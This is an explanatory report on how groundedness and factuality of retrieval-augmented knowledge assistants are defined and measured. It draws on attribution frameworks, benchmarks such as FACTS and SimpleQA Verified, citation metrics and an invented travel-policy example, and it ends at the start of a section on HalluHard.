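# Groundedness and factuality scores for knowledge assistants, and how to set minimum scores for each use

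## Knowledge assistants and the two questions asked of their answers

A knowledge assistant is an AI system that answers questions from a chosen set of documents, usually by searching them first. Companies use them with their staff handbooks, and law firms use them with case reports. The British government has one for the public, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about government services from the guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service built it and released it in the GOV.UK phone app in May 2026 (*GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026).

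A knowledge assistant has an advantage over a general chatbot because somebody chose its documents and can correct them, and readers who doubt an answer can check it against them. But an answer can stray from the documents, and the documents can be wrong. People who test these systems therefore ask whether the documents support each statement in an answer and whether the statement is true. The two questions usually have the same answer, so it is easy to treat them as one.

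### How an assistant finds passages and writes from them

Most knowledge assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, a method that Lewis, Perez and colleagues set out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They cut Wikipedia into pieces of 100 words, 21 million in all, and had a neural network turn each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training had shaped the network so that a question and a passage that answers it get similar vectors. When a question came in, the system turned it into a vector too, picked out the handful of pieces that matched best, and joined each of them to the question. A language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) then wrote an answer from the combination. For a question x, an answer y and passages z, the arithmetic is:

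p(y | x) ≈ Σ p_η(z | x) · p_θ(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the best-matching passages. The first factor is the weight the search gives to a passage, and the second is the probability that the language model writes y after reading the question and that passage. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. They affect this probability whatever the passage contains, which causes a good deal of trouble.

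Current assistants mostly follow this outline. *GOV.UK Chat*, a record that Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) published in October 2025, describes a system that searches about 100,000 web pages, split at their headings into roughly 700,000 chunks. The system finds chunks close in meaning to the question, one of Anthropic's Claude models writes an answer from them, and the user sees links to the source pages. Some newer assistants let the model run the search itself, over several rounds. In the tests on company documents reported in *AgenticRAG* (2026), the models searched, opened files and looked for text inside them, taking between four and five such steps for a typical question.

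Whatever the route, the text that the assistant receives in this way, or that it cites as support, is the source passage.

### Knowledge from training

A language model holds a great deal of information before anyone connects it to a document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) calls this parametric knowledge and defines it as the knowledge that a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights. In an early experiment, Lewis and colleagues tested their system on real questions that people had typed into Google. When none of the passages it retrieved contained the right answer, the system still gave that answer 11.8% of the time, whereas a system that could only copy text from the passages would have scored zero.

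Later models did this far more often. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted test questions by whether the passages held enough information to answer them. When they didn't, the leading models of 2024 were right 35–62% of the time. Some of these correct answers were luck, since a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. In other cases, the passage contained only part of the answer. One question asked which role an actress from a certain film had played in a television series. The passage listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to supply the role. Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers given without enough information.

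Relying on what the model remembers from training is convenient until the remembered fact is wrong or out of date. Builders therefore try to prevent it, and DSIT records that GOV.UK Chat instructs the model to ignore its training data. There is evidence, though, that models often fail to follow such instructions. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, built 983 test cases from the logs of working company assistants. In 227 of them the documents were on the right topic but lacked the answer, so the model should have declined to answer. The best of 13 models declined 42.7% of the time, and one of the weaker ones only 6.6%. Results were only a little better in cases that included instructions for handling gaps in the evidence, with a clear improvement in two of the 13 models. This comparison is loose, because the cases with and without such instructions were different cases. Miao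 and colleagues suggest that declining is hard because the model has to judge whether the evidence is enough, and to keep what it learned in training apart from what it has just retrieved. The models they tested date from 2025 and stronger ones have come out since, but the newer models' answers still depend on their trained parameters, the θ in the formula.

A link under an answer doesn't show that the answer came from the linked page either. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that in up to 57% of citations the model had not relied on the document it cited. It had produced the statement from its prior knowledge and attached a matching source afterwards. The cited page may well support the statement, so a reader who checks it will be satisfied, but a model that works this way will produce an unsupported statement when there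 is no matching page.

Whether a model relies more on documents or on its memory seems to depend on the task. In the work that Augenstein summarises, models tended to follow the documents when the two conflicted in claim-checking tasks, but relied more on memory for common-sense questions. A doctored passage swayed the models more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change often, which is roughly the reverse of what we would want. She calls the matter "still poorly understood".

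### Support and truth

An answer usually makes several statements, so testers split it into claims, which are single statements that can each be checked separately. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, gives the example of an assistant that makes four claims when answering a question about the side effects of aspirin. Three (stomach irritation, bleeding, and kidney trouble at high doses) are in the passage the assistant received. The fourth, that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients, is correct, but the passage doesn't mention it.

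Groundedness is whether the source passages support a claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. Roughly, a claim is grounded if a careful reader could conclude from those passages alone that it holds. A claim can fail this test because a passage contradicts it (a contradicted claim) or because the passages don't address it (an unsourced claim). *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls these outcomes "refuted" and "ungrounded", and points out that an ungrounded claim may still be true. The heart-attack claim is true but unsourced.

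Factuality is whether a claim is true. Testers can't look up the truth directly for thousands of answers, so they compare the answers with a trusted reference set, either questions with checked answers or documents they accept as correct. Comparing by hand is slow, so testers often use a judge, a language model that decides whether a claim or an answer passes. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method, used to compare different systems. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), for example, tests an assistant with 500 questions and gives it half a million invented company documents to search.

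Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. Many papers use "faithfulness" to mean groundedness. More confusingly, as Tay (2025) complains in *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*, some benchmarks use "factuality" for both groundedness and truth. In his example, an assistant receives a passage on the height and age of the Eiffel Tower and answers that the tower is in Paris. The answer is true but not grounded in the passage, so it is factual in only one of the two senses.

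Systems that do well on one question may not do well on the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks from Google, tested models both on keeping to a given document and on answering factual questions from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on the document test and 57.1% on the memory test, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and 30.6%. The tests use different questions of different difficulty, so the gap between one model's two scores means little. Comparing the two models on each test is more informative, and o3 was well behind on the document test but well ahead on the memory test.

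The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists groundedness and factual accuracy as separate quality criteria. A response is grounded if it strictly follows the content that the search retrieved, and factually accurate if all its facts agree with GOV.UK sources. The two can differ even though both are judged against content from the same website. If the search retrieves the page with the general rule but misses the page with the exception, an answer can strictly follow the retrieved content and still mislead the user.

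### Six claims about a travel policy

An invented example shows how the two questions divide the claims in an answer. A company's travel policy allows staff abroad to claim up to £60 a day for meals, requires receipts, and states that expense claims must reach the finance team within 30 days of return. The company raised the limit to £70 last month but has not updated the document. An employee who is about to leave for France and will be back on 1 March asks the company's knowledge assistant how to get reimbursed for meals. The assistant finds the policy and writes a short, confident answer that makes six claims.

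| | Claim | Against the policy | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You need receipts. | Grounded | True |
| 2 | The limit is £60 a day. | Grounded | False |
| 3 | Your deadline is 31 March. | Grounded, by inference | True |
| 4 | Expense claims go to your line manager. | Contradicted | False |
| 5 | France uses the euro. | Unsourced | True |
| 6 | The company never covers alcohol. | Unsourced | False |

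The policy states claim 1 directly. Claim 3 takes one more step, because the date 31 March is not in the policy but follows from the 30-day rule and the date of return. Claim 4 contradicts the policy, which names the finance team. The policy mentions neither currencies nor alcohol, so claims 5 and 6 must have come from elsewhere, presumably from training. Many companies refuse to pay for alcohol, and a model that has read a lot of travel policies could easily produce that rule, but this company does pay for a drink with dinner.

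In claim 2, the assistant has done what its builders wanted and still misinformed the employee, and there is good evidence that this happens with real documents. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. It took questions that a model answered correctly without any documents, then gave the model one outdated document. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the outdated answer or otherwise got it wrong on 74 of 83 medical questions. In two families of open models, Llama and Qwen, the outdated document overturned 30% and 37% of correct answers when the prompt had no instruction to trust it, and 66% and 75% when the prompt told the model to follow it. So an instruction that ought to raise groundedness can lower factuality when the documents are old.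 Showing models the dates helped only modestly, but the larger models almost always switched their answers once the prompt stated when the old rule had stopped applying.

If the assistant had instead written £70, based on some trace of the new rule, its claim would have been true but would have contradicted the policy. A groundedness test would have lowered the assistant's score for giving the figure the employee most needed.

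The policy supports claims 1, 2 and 3, so groundedness is three out of six. Claims 1, 3 and 5 are true, so factuality is also three out of six. Only claims 1 and 3 pass both tests, and the other four each fail at least one. The two scores alone don't determine this overlap, because with three passes on each test, the number of claims that pass both can be anything from zero to three. In general, if a share G of the claims is grounded and a share F is true, the share that is both lies between G + F − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of G and F. An assistant that scores 90% on each test may have as few as 80% of its claims both grounded and true.

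The four faulty claims also differ in how much harm they do. Claim 2 costs the employee up to £10 a day. Claim 4 could cost the whole reimbursement if the form sits on a manager's desk until April. Claim 6 costs the price of some wine. Claim 5 costs nothing, although the assistant should not have made it if its builders had told it to keep to the policy.

Anyone who runs a knowledge assistant has to decide how high its scores must be for its intended use. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the answers rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that after two public pilots the team felt confident enough to open the service more widely. The marking was strict, and many of the answers that failed had dealt with only part of the question. The team compares its 90% with industry benchmarks and consumer chatbots,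 but doesn't say what score would have been too low. An accuracy of 90% may be enough for a parent who asks about free childcare and can check the linked page, but it would be alarming in an assistant that tells nurses what dose to give.

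## What it means for a claim to be grounded

A minimum groundedness score is useful only if different markers give an answer roughly the same score. The rough test so far is whether a careful reader could conclude from the passages alone that a claim holds, which leaves markers a lot of room to disagree. For instance, one marker will let an assistant add up figures from two different pages, and another won't. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a more exact definition, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which settles some of these disagreements and makes the others easier to see.

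### The "according to" test

The definition begins with the standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know the time at which it applies. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" is a standalone proposition. "He was 25 years old" isn't, because "he" could be anybody. "George Harrison was 25 years old" isn't one either, because he was 25 for only one year and the sentence doesn't indicate which moment it is about.

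The time matters because the same sentence can be true in one year and false in another. Harrison died on 29 November 2001, so "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and true in 2021. AIS therefore applies to a pair (s, t) of a sentence s and a time t. The time is especially important for knowledge assistants because their answers often contain phrases like "the current rate" and "from next month".

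Along with the sentence, the system has to supply P, one or more parts of some larger body of text K. K might be the whole of Wikipedia and P a single paragraph, or K might be a staff handbook and P two of its sections. The test is then:

A claim s, read as of time t, is attributable to a source P if and only if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to P, s".

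Suppose a paragraph says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album, "Wonderwall Music", came out in November 1968. It doesn't mention his age, but most people would agree that, according to the paragraph, he was 25 when the album came out, so that claim is grounded.

The generic hearer is an idealised person who understands the language and knows nothing special about the speaker. Real markers differ in background and expertise, so Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each answer and took the majority view. Agreement was moderate to high. The definition leaves the "chosen level of confidence" to whoever runs the test, and an assistant for nurses might need a higher level than one for film fans.

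Most sentences in a conversation depend on earlier ones for their meaning. For example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, the system names it, the user asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Before anyone can check this reply, they have to rewrite it so that it means the same thing outside the conversation. Linguists call the rewritten sentence an explicature, and here it would be "George Harrison was 25 years old when his first solo album came out". If the system had replied "the band was The Beatles", nobody could tell which band it meant, so the reply would fail before anyone looked at a source.

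"Your deadline is 31 March" in the travel-policy example needs the same step. Adding the date from the employee's question turns it into "Expense claims for a trip that ends on 1 March must reach the finance team by 31 March", which a marker can test against the policy.

Rashkin and colleagues had their markers decide whether a reply was clear before showing them the source. They found this order crucial for keeping the markers strict. People are used to working out what others mean in conversation, so a marker who can already see the source may unknowingly use it to make sense of a vague reply.

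The definition does not require s to be true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures, which testers can use alongside AIS. This gives the marker much less to do. To judge "According to P, s", they need only the claim and the passage, whereas to judge s itself they would have to do research and decide which authorities to believe. The drawback is that the outdated £60 meal limit in the travel policy passes. So does a claim that the model produced from memory, if the page it cites happens to match.

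### Where careful readers disagree

When a system calculates a figure from a source, the arithmetic is often easier to accept than the assumptions behind it. Rashkin and colleagues describe a passage that gives the running times of three films, with 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of "The Fellowship of the Ring", 179 for "The Two Towers" and 201 for "The Return of the King". A system concludes that the whole "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the second and third figures are also for the theatrical editions, which the passage doesn't state. Rashkin and colleagues list the case as difficult and don't decide whether the passage supports the conclusion.

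Calculations are riskier when the figures come from separate documents. If one company page allows £60 a day for meals and another allows £150 a night for hotels, an assistant may tell an employee that they can spend £210 a day. That is correct only if both limits apply to the same staff and the same trips. A sensible rule for markers is to accept the calculation when the passages supply every figure and show that the figures can be combined.

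Common knowledge is harder to limit, because no reader can do without it. Even to understand "his debut solo album" in the Harrison paragraph, a reader needs to know that George is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums. It helps to distinguish knowledge that connects a passage to a claim from knowledge that is itself the claim. "You can claim up to £60 a day in France" follows from a policy for staff abroad once the reader adds that France is abroad. But "France uses the euro" isn't grounded in that policy, because nobody would say that according to the travel policy France uses the euro, even if they know it does. Later sections discuss how to treat true claims of that kind.

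What counts as common knowledge also depends on the reader. A nurse knows that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug and would accept a leaflet about one as support for a claim about the other, while an office worker hired to mark answers might reject it. Rashkin and colleagues let their markers skip sources that required expert knowledge. A hospital has to include its own guidelines, so it needs markers who know about as much as the assistant's users.

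AIS is strict about paraphrase. Markers must fail an answer if it is misleadingly worded, omits important context, or changes even slight details of the source. The policy allows staff to claim *up to* £60 a day, so "you get £60 a day for meals" fails. Assistants can easily make this kind of error because short, confident sentences tend to drop qualifiers such as "may" and "up to". A paraphrase that makes a weaker claim than the source is usually safe. For example, if a report gives revenue of $847.2 million, an answer can say that revenue was over $800 million. The exception is a weaker claim that hides something, such as a general rule given without the condition attached to it.

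### What the word "supported" leaves out

These cases suggest that a yes-or-no verdict loses information. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue this in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, with the person who has to check the answer in mind. They gave four commercial systems a made-up quarterly report containing the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million" and asked for the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2025. One system returned the bare figure, one returned the figure with the words around it, one wrote "over $847 million", and one wrote that revenue in the quarter was US$847.2 million. A marker could reasonably pass all four, but the last answer treats "revenue" and "total revenue" as the same thing, and the user may have meant something narrower.

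Sarkar and colleagues propose replacing the single label with a set of support relations that would describe how a claim follows from its source. Their examples illustrate how checking differs from one relation to the next.

| Relation | Source | Claim | What the checker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "Total revenue reached $847.2 million" | The same words | Find the words |
| Paraphrase | "Total revenue reached $847.2 million" | Revenue was US$847.2 million | Compare the meanings |
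| Deduction | "The cat sat on the mat" | The cat is able to sit | Follow the step |
| Deduction with an added assumption | "The cat sat on the mat" | An animal sat on the mat | Find the assumption and decide whether it holds |

The assumption in the last row, that a cat is an animal, is harmless. The one in the film example is less certain, and the one in the hotel example could cost an employee money, yet all three claims would get the same "supported" label. Some questions require the assistant to assume more. If a user asks whether the company in the report is doing well, the assistant has to choose what "well" means and which figures count, and nothing in the report can settle that.

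Readers rarely have time to check every claim, and Sarkar and colleagues argue that labels of this sort would help them choose which claims to check. They also worry that a plain "supported" label may discourage readers from checking at all. This is plausible, but they have not finished the taxonomy or tested it on markers or readers. The main difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that almost any inference can be described as needing some hidden premise. If markers can't agree on which premises are worth recording, the extra labels will make scores less consistent. In the meantime, a testing team can get some of the benefit with little extra work by having markers write down any assumption they needed to pass a claim.

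### Retrieved passages and cited passages

AIS requires the system to supply P but does not specify which passages belong in it. An assistant may retrieve ten passages, write an answer from them and link to two. If P includes all ten, the score measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer. Restricting P to the passages cited for each claim measures whether readers who follow the links will find support for that claim. A high score is harder to achieve with this restriction, because the model has to write a supported claim and attach the right source to it.

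Testers use two measures for citations. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited passages fully support, counting only claims that need a source. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. (Some citations support only half of a claim. One reasonable choice is to count them when the citations for that claim together support all of it.) An invented answer with five claims and five citations shows how far the measures can differ:

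| Claim | Does any retrieved passage support it? | Citations given | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | No | 1 | 0 |

Four of the five claims (80%) are grounded when checked against everything the assistant retrieved. Citation recall is lower, at 40%, because claim 3 has the wrong link and claim 4 has none. Citation precision is 60%, because three of the five citations support the claims they are attached to.

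Where users are expected to check answers for themselves, a team should set minimums for both citation recall and citation precision, because an assistant can score well on one and badly on the other. In this example, attaching every retrieved passage to every claim would raise recall to 80%, but precision would drop sharply and users would have to find the useful link among useless ones. If the assistant cited a source only when it copied a sentence word for word, its precision would be excellent, but most of its claims would have no link.

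### FACTS Grounding, a test that puts the definition to work

FACTS Grounding is the document test in the FACTS Leaderboard. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with a public leaderboard, and *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The paper's idea of a fully grounded answer comes from Rashkin and colleagues.

The benchmark has 1,719 examples. Google published 860 and keeps the other 859 private so that developers can't tune their models to the whole set. Each example has a document from the web, a request written by a person, and an instruction to rely on the document alone, such as "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." The documents come from fields like finance, medicine, law and retail. They average about 2,500 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads) and can be as long as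 32,000. One request is for a summary of a French hospital's study of pregnancies after 40, and another is for an explanation of how window-cleaning robots work.

Judges then check each answer. One of the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues wrote requires the judge to label every sentence separately. Its example is a two-line document stating that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. Given that document, "Apples are red" is supported, "Bananas are green" is contradictory, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support. The judge may use knowledge of the world only where it is "truly trivial", and a much stricter rule on common knowledge would be unworkable.

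In FACTS, an answer passes only if every claim that needs support has it. One ungrounded claim fails the whole answer, whether that claim is contradicted, unsourced or even true. An answer that evades the request also fails. The final score is the share of answers that pass, averaged over the judges (a later section covers the judges' errors). An answer with 19 grounded claims and one ungrounded claim therefore scores the same as an entirely made-up answer, and a model with a FACTS score of 70% can have a much higher share of grounded claims.

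The test deliberately leaves out much of the difficulty discussed above. Jacovi and colleagues told the people who wrote the requests to avoid anything that required mathematics, logical reasoning or expert knowledge, and later removed examples that did. This makes the verdicts clearer, but it also makes a good score weak evidence about an assistant that has to add up allowances or work out deadlines.

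Scores have been lower than one might expect, given that the model is supplied with the document. In the December 2025 results from Cheng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed with between 69% and 70%, too close to rank with a margin of about two points either way. Newer models did not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored below its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5. By the end of March 2026 the top score had risen to 76.17%, for GPT-5.2, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks public leaderboards.

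These figures come from the second version of the benchmark, which uses the same examples as the first but different judges and a revised judge prompt. The best score in the first version's published results was 83.6%, for an experimental release of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Because the judging changed, the lower scores in the second version don't show that the models got worse. But a company that required at least 80% on FACTS Grounding could have chosen between three models when the first results came out, while none of the 15 models in the December 2025 results would have qualified. Anyone setting a minimum score therefore has to specify the version of the test and the judges along with the number.

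### Claims grounded in poor sources

FACTS Grounding instructs models to follow the document even where it conflicts with what they learned in training, so an answer that repeats a mistaken document will pass. A score that rewards this is not worth much unless somebody also measures source quality, which Rashkin and colleagues treat as a separate matter. A company that chooses its assistant's documents has at least had the chance to measure their quality, but when an assistant searches the open web, nobody has approved the pages it will find.

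Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, measured both in or shortly before October 2025. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine, and local issues. They put these to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat through each service's ordinary web pages, with web search on. They wrote some prompts as a fact-checker trying to verify the claim and others as someone who already believed it.

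A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then split each answer into single factual statements and checked each one against the sources the assistant had cited. The groundedness score is the share of statements that at least one cited source supports. Credible groundedness is the share that at least one credible cited source supports. The researchers judged credibility mainly by Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, which cover about 8,000 websites, and added their own categories, counting government sites and research publications as credible.

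| Assistant | Groundedness | Credible groundedness | Groundedness, local issues | Credible groundedness, local issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.0% | 81.1% | 81.2% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 75.5% | 82.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.6% |
| Qwen Chat | 74.1% | 71.6% | 69.6% | 52.8% |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4o on groundedness but slightly lower on credible groundedness, so a buyer's choice between them could depend on which score the buyer looked at. The gaps are widest for local issues, where GPT-5 loses almost 19 points.

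Much of the 19-point gap between GPT-5's overall and credible groundedness on local issues probably comes from websites that have no credibility rating, such as small local news outlets, which may be reliable. Statements supported by sources rated as *not* credible were rare, at 2.9% for GPT-5 on local issues and 1.4% overall. Subtracting one score from the other is also unreliable because the judge model assessed support from each class of source separately, and its verdicts were evidently sometimes inconsistent. On health claims, for example, Qwen Chat's credible groundedness (80.8%) was higher than its overall groundedness (77.3%), which would be impossible if every statement counted as credibly grounded were also counted as grounded overall.

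Some answers relied heavily on bad sources, even though the averages for such sources were low. Qwen Chat seldom cited a non-credible source, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer rested on such sources. Across the four assistants, Vykopal and colleagues found around 130 citations of disinformation sites on the war in Ukraine, about three-quarters of them linked to Russian propaganda outlets. Readers would have seen the usual row of links in these answers, which would have scored well on an ordinary groundedness test.

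A team can build source quality into the score by counting a claim only when at least one acceptable source supports it, and by reporting claims that rest on unrated sources separately so that nobody mistakes them for claims that rest on bad ones. Ratings of whole websites are a crude measure of source quality, however, and they don't help inside a company, where every document has the same publisher. The travel policy is official and belongs to the right department, but its meal limit is wrong. To catch that error, the company would need to record who is responsible for each document, which questions it has authority over, when somebody last checked it and whether anything has replaced it. Then the assistant could at least have warned the employee that nobody had reviewed the £60 limit since the company changed its rules.

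## What it means for an answer to be factual, and what makes a reference set trustworthy

The outdated £60 meal limit passes a groundedness test. A factuality test can catch the error, but only if somebody has learned that the limit is now £70 and added that figure to the reference set. Testers compare answers only with this set, so a factuality score is the rate at which answers agree with a set the testers trust. How well the score measures truth depends on the quality of the set.

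The distinction matters because people tend to ask knowledge assistants about allowances, deadlines and rules, which may have changed recently. It hardly matters for a question like the capital of France.

### What a reference answer needs

A question needs exactly one correct answer before anyone can mark replies to it. OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions released in late 2024, around this idea. Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, kept to short questions because an arbitrary claim is hard to check and a long answer can contain dozens of claims. According to the summary in *HalluLens* (2025), each question needed a single answer that was supported by evidence and would not change over time. Questions to a company assistant rarely come in this form. "What's the meal allowance?" may have one answer for staff at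 home and another for staff abroad, so the company's reference set has to record who is asking.

The answer also needs a date, and often a place. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test of six leading models on American elections, notes that voting rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. So a question about the voter registration deadline has no single answer until somebody names the state and the election.

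Next, the answer should come from whoever has authority over the matter. In September 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined a figure on Stirling Council's website, which gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers in catered accommodation as £8.86. *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026) explains that the rate had been £9.95 since June 2025. The national government sets this rate, and the council's page, though it looked like a good source, was an old copy.

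Finally, someone other than the writer has to check the answer. Two well-known reference sets show how much work that takes and what can still go wrong.

### How Google built FACTS Parametric

FACTS Parametric, the memory test in Google's FACTS Leaderboard, has 2,104 questions. Cheng and colleagues started with questions that many users had shown interest in, then chose those on the least common topics, because questions on popular topics are easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro then searched the web and proposed an answer to each. The researchers kept a question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the proposed answer. Nearly all large models are thought to have been trained on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer suggests that the model failed to recall a fact that was in its training data.

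Cheng and colleagues put the remaining questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without letting them search. They discarded every question that at least one model answered correctly. At this stage, an answer counted as correct if it agreed with Gemini's proposed answer.

Three people then checked each surviving question independently. They could see the proposed answer and a supporting page, but they were told to search the web more widely. They marked an answer as inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if sources disagreed. They also had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer, and a question without one was dropped. If a checker suggested a correction, another person decided whether to accept it or drop the question.

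Few organisations could check answers this thoroughly, but the method still has weaknesses. A checker who sees the proposed answer first can more easily overlook a rival answer than one who has to find the answer alone. The set avoids disputed answers by leaving out contested subjects, so the score doesn't measure how a model handles them. Each fact is also supposed to be permanent or tied to a date in the question, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?", but some questions break this rule. One published example asks for the boxer Cristian Mijares's record and gives 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws, which would be wrong as soon as he fought again.

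The Wikipedia rule makes sense for a test of memory, but it leaves the set with almost no questions that an employee would ask a company assistant.

### What was wrong with SimpleQA's answers

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) kept 1,000 of the 4,326 questions in OpenAI's set. Much of what they removed was repetitive rather than wrong, such as 119 questions that were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also dropped questions whose source websites had restricted the use of their content by AI companies, and thinned out the most common topics and types of answer. They then compared the sources for the remaining 1,218 questions.

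They removed 101 questions because they were ambiguous or their sources pointed to different answers, and another 44 because the sources did not agree closely enough with the recorded number. Where they could, they corrected wrong answers instead of dropping the question. Some dates in the answer key were more or less precise than the question required, and some links were dead or irrelevant.

So 145 of the 1,218 questions, or 12%, had no usable answer. SimpleQA's makers estimated an error rate of about 3%, a figure cited in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). The 12% is not a fair estimate for the whole original set, because when Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they favoured those that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. Three good models can all fail a question because the key is wrong, so filtering for hard questions tends to raise the share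 of questions with mistakes in the key.

The original marking instructions were also too strict about numbers, because they required an answer to match the key to the last significant figure. The key gave the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as 2,111,578, so an answer of 2,111,532 failed for being off by 46. Haas and colleagues gave each numerical answer an acceptable range, about 5% either way for very large quantities and 1% for medium-sized ones, while small counts still had to be exact. The right range depends on the use as well as the size of the number, since a 5% error that is harmless in a castle's visitor count would be a problem in a salary on a payroll.

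These repairs changed the results noticeably, even though the model stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which combines its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted, rose from 54.0% to 58.4% as Haas and colleagues removed the conflicting questions and added the ranges. It then fell to 55.6% when they discarded the 73 easiest remaining questions.

### Hard questions and ordinary error rates

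Benchmark makers look for hard questions because a test on which every model scores 98% can't show which models are better. But a score on hard questions doesn't estimate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. Google used five open models to filter the questions for FACTS Parametric, removing the ones they answered correctly, so those models would score close to zero on the benchmark however well they had done on the original questions.

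Suppose a company's staff ask an assistant 1,000 questions in a month. The assistant gets 2% of the 900 routine questions and 50% of the 100 hard ones wrong, so staff receive 18 + 50 = 68 wrong answers, an error rate of 6.8%. A benchmark of only the hard questions would put the error rate at 50%. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing what share of the real questions are hard, which the benchmark doesn't record.

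A model's score can also depend on which models filtered the questions. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick out difficult questions. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original, and two later Claude models scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while most other models moved by less than two points. This is probably because the new set favoured questions that these models or their close relatives had failed. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is also closely related to one of the filters and its score did not drop, so this can't be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by filtering with open models and ranking only commercial ones.

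A more basic problem for knowledge assistants is that both sets test what a model remembers. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results on SimpleQA Verified once models can use tools such as web search. FACTS Search, another part of Google's leaderboard, is closer to what an assistant does. Most of its 1,884 questions need several steps, such as identifying a drug from its database number and then finding out when a regulator designated it. Three people had to agree that each answer was the only correct one and was unlikely to change in the next five years. The best model in the December 2025 results, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 83.8%. But these questions, too, were filtered for difficulty, so the remaining 16% is not the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro misinforms people who use it to search.

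### Checking long answers claim by claim

An assistant that explains a pension scheme in four paragraphs may make 30 claims, and no single reference answer will cover them all. FActScore, a method from 2023, therefore breaks an answer into small factual claims and checks each one separately, as do most later methods.

The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), from 2024, checks answers using Google. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a language model first rewrites the answer as a list of self-contained claims. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

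SAFE works well for facts that appear in encyclopedias, but it checks claims against only the snippets on the results page, not the full pages. If the evidence is in a table or a footnote, SAFE may mark a true claim as unsupported, and an ambiguous snippet may lead it to mark a false claim as supported. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third verdict, "undecidable", to the usual "supported" and "unsupported". This helps because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a claim is false. A web search would find nothing about an unpublished travel policy, for example, even if every claim about the policy were correct.

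When a judge checks claims on the web, the pages it finds serve as the reference set, but nobody has checked their dates or confirmed that they come from the right authority. A judge that found Stirling Council's old page could have marked the correct rate of £9.95 as wrong.

### HalluHard and the effect of web search

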